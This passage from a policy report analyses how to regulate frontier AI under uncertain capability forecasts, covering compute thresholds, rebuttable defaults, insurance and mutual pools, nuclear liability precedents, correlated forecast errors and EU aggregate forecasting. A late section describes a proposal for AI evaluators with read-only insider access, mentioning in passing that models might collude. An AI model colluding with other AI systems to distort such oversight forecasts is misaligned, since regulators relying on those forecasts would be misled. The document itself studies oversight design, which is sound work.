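A conservative default imposes safeguards on many harmless models even when it works as intended. If the legal limit is a 1% chance of crossing a capability threshold, 99 out of 100 models forecast exactly at that limit will turn out to be below the threshold. Those false alarms are acceptable only if the safeguards impose little burden compared with the loss they prevent.

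The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may cover more models than intended. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

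Raising the threshold makes sense for a rule about the most advanced models, because the frontier keeps moving, but less sense for a rule about danger. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is still dangerous after better models appear, and better algorithms let developers build such a model with less compute every year. A threshold tied to a fixed danger would therefore have to fall, unless society becomes better at defending itself. Erben and colleagues recognise that these aims call for moving the threshold in opposite directions, and leave the choice to policymakers.

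Defaults can also favour large companies. Safeguards costing $20 million a year take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, and 20% at one that earns $100 million. A large company also has more past forecasts to justify a smaller margin. If two developers both estimate a σ of 1, the one with 20 past forecasts needs a margin of about 10 months and the one with five needs more than 13.

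Pistillo and colleagues reply that training near the frontier costs millions of dollars, so a compute threshold spares small companies, universities and individual researchers. A company two years behind the frontier would also be about six doublings below it, which is enough to satisfy even a wide margin if the frontier hasn't crossed the danger threshold. New companies close to the frontier are at the greatest disadvantage, because they need a lot of money to get there but may have little revenue to pay for safeguards. The Code lets small signatories give less detail in their reports, but this doesn't reduce the cost of security or classifiers.

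### Keeping a reason to forecast well

If a permanent default imposed the same duties on every model above a compute threshold, whatever its developer forecast, better forecasting couldn't reduce a developer's costs. Developers would therefore have no legal reason to improve their forecasts. They would still forecast for their own planning, but might spend little on predicting dangerous capabilities.

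A right to rebut the default restores that incentive. Suppose a developer's median forecast is three doublings below the danger threshold, and the law requires safeguards unless the chance of crossing it is under 1%. If σ is 2, the chance is 6.7% and the developer has to add the safeguards. If it can reduce σ to 1, the chance falls to 0.13% and it can claim an exemption. If the safeguards would cost $50 million, the developer has good reason to spend several million on more small training runs and better tests.

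The same right gives developers a reason to understate their forecasts. A regulator would have to examine the evidence behind M and σ. It should grant the exemption only until the next checkpoint, where a test can confirm or end it. A developer whose careful forecast proves wrong would have to add safeguards from that point on, but would face a penalty only if it had misled the regulator or failed to report a change.

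The standard of proof must also be one that a good forecast can meet. If a regulator demands certainty, nobody will rebut the default, and it will be permanent in practice. The AI Act's words "sufficiently substantiated" leave room for a reasonable standard, but Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The chairs and vice-chairs asked for a rapid and reliable way to contest the presumption. If the Commission took six months to decide about a 100-day training run, the provider would carry the extra duties for the whole run, however good its forecast was.

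## Pooling losses and pooling forecasts

Even with frequent tests and wide safety margins, some models will turn out to be more dangerous than their developers predicted. Developers can share the cost of the damage when that happens, or they can combine their forecasts beforehand to make a large error less likely. Both kinds of pooling depend on the developers' errors being unrelated, so they work badly when a single event makes all the forecasts wrong.

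### Insurance, mutuals and funds

Under compulsory insurance, a developer can't train or release a covered model without a policy that meets a legal minimum. The developer pays a premium, and if the model causes covered harm, the insurer pays what the developer owes the victims, after a deductible and up to a limit. Suppose a model causes $2 billion of damage, the deductible is $20 million and the insurer pays the next $500 million. After paying the deductible, the developer still owes $1.48 billion. If it has only $1 billion left, victims or taxpayers bear the remaining $480 million.

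A mutual is an insurer owned by its members. Members pay premiums each year and promise to pay more, through "calls", if claims exceed what the mutual holds. If five AI developers each paid in $50 million and one of them caused a $1 billion loss in the first year, the mutual would have $250 million and would have to call for another $150 million from each member. Shipowners have covered their liabilities this way since the nineteenth century. The member that caused a loss pays any part of it above an agreed maximum.

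A compensation fund raises its money through a levy. Under the international conventions on oil spills, the shipowner pays first, up to a limit, and a fund then pays up to a second limit. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay the levy. If valid claims exceed the second limit, every claimant gets the same proportion of its claim. An AI fund could charge developers according to their training compute. It could also pay victims when nobody can prove which model was responsible, such as after a cyberattack that used several models.

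All three normally pay for harm, so they pay nothing when a wrong forecast hurts nobody. Insurance pays only when the developer is liable, so under a negligence rule even a large policy wouldn't cover harm from an unforeseeable ability. A no-fault fund would cover that harm, and so would insurance under strict liability.

### The Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear power combines compulsory insurance with an industry pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy the maximum private liability insurance available, which has been $500 million per site since 2024. If an accident costs more, every operator pays a share of the excess, whoever caused the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current rules cap each operator's share at about $158 million per reactor per accident, payable at no more than $24.7 million a year. A surcharge of up to 5% can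 be added.

Suppose an accident causes $3 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of about 95 reactors share the other $2.5 billion, or roughly $26 million per reactor. Together, the two layers cover up to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether and how to compensate the remaining victims. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

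The second layer has never had to pay. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, all from the first layer. The scheme can therefore pay small claims, but nobody knows how well operators would meet a bill of $158 million per reactor. That bill might come just after regulators had shut down similar reactors for inspection.

Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they studied, because an accident could cost more than the industry can pay. They note that capping liability doesn't limit the damage, but they would still offer a cap to developers that accept federal certification and document safety thoroughly. They also want to adopt the nuclear rule that an operator remains liable for harm caused by third parties if its security was inadequate. This rule matters more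 for AI, because misuse by customers or thieves is one of the main dangers.

Cristian Trout made a more detailed proposal in 2024. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would have to insure that liability. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter regulation, as they have in nuclear power. Also in 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed compulsory insurance along with punitive damages for smaller accidents that show a developer was running an uninsurable risk.

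The nuclear scheme's numbers are hard to apply to AI. If five AI developers each owed $158 million, they would add only $790 million to their private insurance. Each would have to owe about $3 billion to match the nuclear scheme's $16 billion. The law could charge per model or per unit of compute instead of per company, but the same few companies would pay.

### What AI insurance covers

Companies can already buy some AI insurance, but most of it does not cover the dangerous kind of forecasting error, in which a model can do more than its developer expected. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a similar policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies pay when a system does worse than promised, for example when a customer-service chatbot starts giving more wrong answers.

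General insurance policies are becoming less useful for AI losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to a company's general liability policy that excludes injury and damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion, written for several kinds of liability policy, that rules out claims arising from almost any use, development or deployment of AI. Since 2023, Lloyd's has also required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude catastrophic losses from state-backed attacks, so a victim of the worst AI-assisted attack might recover little from its own insurance.

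AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered setting aside investors' money for claims. Insurers' main worry was that one developer's mistake could produce thousands of claims at once. A law that required $10 billion of private cover might therefore amount to a ban on training, because no one may be willing to sell that much.

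### Incentives inside a pool

Sharing losses through a mutual gives each member less reason to prevent them. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by two percentage points. It saves $20 million on average, so a developer that bears the whole loss will pay for it. In a mutual with five equal members, the developer gets only $4 million of that saving, so it won't pay for the precaution.

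Pooling fines for missed forecasts would be worse. In the earlier example, a $52 million fine was just large enough to cancel the $10 million a developer could gain by shading its forecast. If five developers shared their fines equally, the one that shaded would bear only about $2 million of the extra expected fines and still gain about $8 million. A mutual would protect honest developers from bad luck, but it would remove most of the deterrent. The law should let developers pool compensation for victims but not penalties.

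A deductible restores some of the incentive to take care. If the developer had to pay the first $500 million of any loss itself, the precaution would save it $10 million on its own share and another $2 million through the mutual, which is enough to justify the cost. A deductible that large might bankrupt a smaller company, though.

Premiums that depend on safeguards can achieve the same result without such a large deductible. The developer will take the precaution as long as the discount is above $10 million, even if it is less than the full $20 million that the precaution saves. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and the mutual that insures the plants against property damage considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. Research that Kierans and colleagues cite, based partly on interviews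 with insurers, found that good records of how a nuclear company manages its risks can improve its access to insurance.

This answers the objection only in part. An insurer can check whether a developer guards its model weights or runs its tests on time, but it has no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate how much those safeguards reduce the risk. Before training, it also has to price a model that doesn't exist yet, so its premium depends on the same capability forecast and will be too low if the forecast is too low.

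A mutual also gives its members a direct interest in one another's safety rules. Some developers' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let them go further with their own models if a competitor has released an unsafe one. The EU's AI Office told signatories of the Code of Practice in July 2026 that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Members of a mutual would share any losses if one of them used its clause, so they would have good reason to demand a veto or a higher premium.

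### When errors move together

The benefit of pooling depends on how closely the members' errors are related. Suppose n developers' errors each have standard deviation s, and every pair of errors has correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average error is the sum divided by n, so its variance contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of r·s², all divided by n²:

variance of the average = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[(1 − r)/n + r]

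The first part, (1 − r)/n, shrinks as more developers join, but the second part, r, does not. The table shows how much the standard deviation falls compared with a single developer's.

| Developers | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 19% | 8% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% | 13% |
| 20 | 78% | 42% | 15% |
| No limit | 100% | 45% | 16% |

With r at 0.7, five forecasts are worth only about 1.3 independent ones, and inviting 15 more developers barely helps.

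The same arithmetic applies to losses, because a member of an equal mutual pays the average of everyone's losses. If each of five developers has a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion loss in a year, each pays an average of $50 million a year, with or without the mutual. The standard deviation of a member's yearly cost is $218 million alone, $97 million in a mutual if the losses are independent, and $190 million in a mutual if the correlation between losses, r, is 0.7. Losses could easily be correlated, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models, and a flaw in software that all the developers use could expose them at the same time.

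Forecasting errors are probably related for similar reasons. Developers train small models, fit similar curves to similar tests, read the same research and hire one another's staff. An advance that their curves leave out will therefore make all their forecasts too low. For example, developers who forecast mathematics scores in early 2024 from pretraining alone would probably all have missed the later gains from reinforcement learning. Nobody has published the correlation between developers' forecasting errors, so 0.7 is an illustration and the true figure could be higher or lower.

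Correlation also makes a group of forecasts look more accurate than it is. Suppose the error in each forecast of a model's time horizon has a standard deviation of two doublings, and r is 0.7. The five forecasts will differ from one another with a standard deviation of about 1.1 doublings, because they share the rest of the error. A regulator who treated them as independent would conclude from this spread that the error in their average had a standard deviation of about half a doubling. The actual figure is 1.7 doublings, more than three times as large.

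For the 32-hour threshold used earlier, a single forecast with a standard deviation of two doublings needed a safety margin of about 19 months of progress. Averaging five forecasts of the same quantity would reduce that to about eight months if their errors were independent, but only to about 16 months if the correlation between errors (r) were 0.7. Averaging also does not remove a shared bias. If all five developers file forecasts one doubling below what they expect, the average will be one doubling below their average expectation.

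### The EU's aggregate forecasts

The EU Code of Practice lets signatories use aggregate forecasts when they estimate when they will reach their next risk tier, and in 2026 the AI Office began discussing how to produce some. The European Commission's account of the Signatory Taskforce's meeting on 27 March describes a proposal to put forecasting questions to signatories twice a year, then anonymise and combine their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert surveys described earlier, was to help. Signatories asked what the exercise would mean for their compliance.

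It should be clear how taking part affects compliance, because a company will be more candid if it knows that an honest answer can't be used against it. Taking part shouldn't count as compliance by itself, since each signatory still has to justify its own estimate. But if the AI Office compared each company's anonymous answers with its official filing, companies would soon make the two match.

It is unclear whether the exercise has gone ahead. CADE's summary of the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, lists monitoring of how people use models, marginal-risk clauses, copyright and an overview of current initiatives, but no decision on forecasts. The AI Office published its account of that meeting on 3 August, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. By then the Office had gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and on 29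 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists their subjects as safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring after release, training data and copyright. Forecasting doesn't seem to have been an early priority.

If the exercise does run, how the AI Office combines the answers will matter a great deal. Suppose five developers expect to reach a tier in 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029 and 2030. The average is the middle of 2028, but a regulator preparing for the first such model needs its staff and tests ready in 2027.

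An average can also hide the most useful answer. If one developer has made an advance that its competitors don't know about, it may forecast a time horizon of 32 hours while the other four forecast 4 hours. Averaging the forecasts in doublings gives about 6 hours, and the median is 4. The AI Office should therefore look at the highest and earliest answers as well as the middle, and when one answer is far from the rest, ask that developer for its reasons in confidence.

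### Few firms and competition law

Few companies could take part. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone. But the Commission says this chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, and many of the 21 are much smaller companies. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. A pool with the same members would lack some of the forecasts most likely to differ from the others, and a voluntary mutual would not cover the three companies' losses.

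Forecasts are also hard to keep anonymous in a small group. This matters because a forecast of when a company will reach a new tier is close to a forecast of its next product launch. In a group of two, each company can work out the other's answer exactly from the average and its own. In a group of five, each can work out the average of the other four, which may still reveal something if only one of them has a large model in training.

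Competition law constrains the pooling of forecasts. EU law can treat an exchange of commercially sensitive plans between competitors as a restriction of competition, even if they never agree on prices. American authorities used to offer health-care companies a safe harbour for surveys of prices and costs. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be at least three months old, at least five companies had to contribute to each figure, and none could account for more than 25% of it. The guidance never protected exchanges about future plans, and the authorities withdrew it in 2023. The AI Office could reduce the legal risk by collecting companies' answers itself or through an independent body, asking about capabilities instead of launch dates, and publishing only ranges.

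Loss pools have a more favorable precedent. The mutual clubs that insure most of the world's shipping share their largest claims with one another. In 1999 the European Commission accepted this sharing because no club could have offered so much cover alone. AI developers could make the same argument for a catastrophe pool, but they would find it much harder to justify using the pool to agree on which models to release.

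### Forecasts by AI systems with inside access

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes pooling forecasts from AI evaluators instead of asking the companies for their opinions. An outside or government agency would run several evaluators with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would separately forecast the probability of specified disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead if the developer's current plans continued. A high enough probability would trigger a pause, which could end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

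The evaluators would run in secure environments and output only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator, so competitors wouldn't learn one another's plans. Developers that hid information would face penalties up to criminal liability. Abaluck would first test the evaluators on frequent outcomes, such as release dates and the scores of unreleased models, because disasters are too rare to test their calibration.

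Accuracy is the main uncertainty. In June 2026, Abaluck found that the best language models did about as well on forecasting tests as the median member of the public, and worse than superforecasters. By September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) described the best models as approaching superforecasters' accuracy. It also introduced a public dashboard of catastrophic risk forecasts from several leading models. These results cover many kinds of questions and don't establish that a model can predict a new hacking ability from a developer's logs.

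Abaluck would use models from different companies to make collusion harder, which should also make their errors less alike. But models trained on much the same text may share blind spots, in which case pooling their forecasts reduces error only as far as the correlation formula allows, as with the other pools. One option in the proposal is to act on the highest of several disaster probabilities. If five risks are equal and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error, the highest estimate will be about 1.2 standard deviations too high on average, so a threshold set for a single risk would cause too many pauses.

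### Losses beyond any pool

Some losses are too large for any group of developers to cover. The usual answer is to add layers, with the developer paying first, then a private insurer, then an industry pool and finally the state. The state can charge for its layer so that developers don't get free protection against the worst outcomes. In a second 2024 proposal, Trout would make developers pay the government a fee based on the risk they create. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers even when nobody can check them against an outcome. The fee would then depend on a pooled forecast, and it would be too low if an advance surprised every expert.

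Pooled money can pay to rebuild a power grid or compensate people for a shutdown, but it can't do much for the dead. After a catastrophe that killed most people, there would be nobody to pay claims or collect them, so for harms on that scale a pool can at most give developers a financial reason to be careful beforehand.
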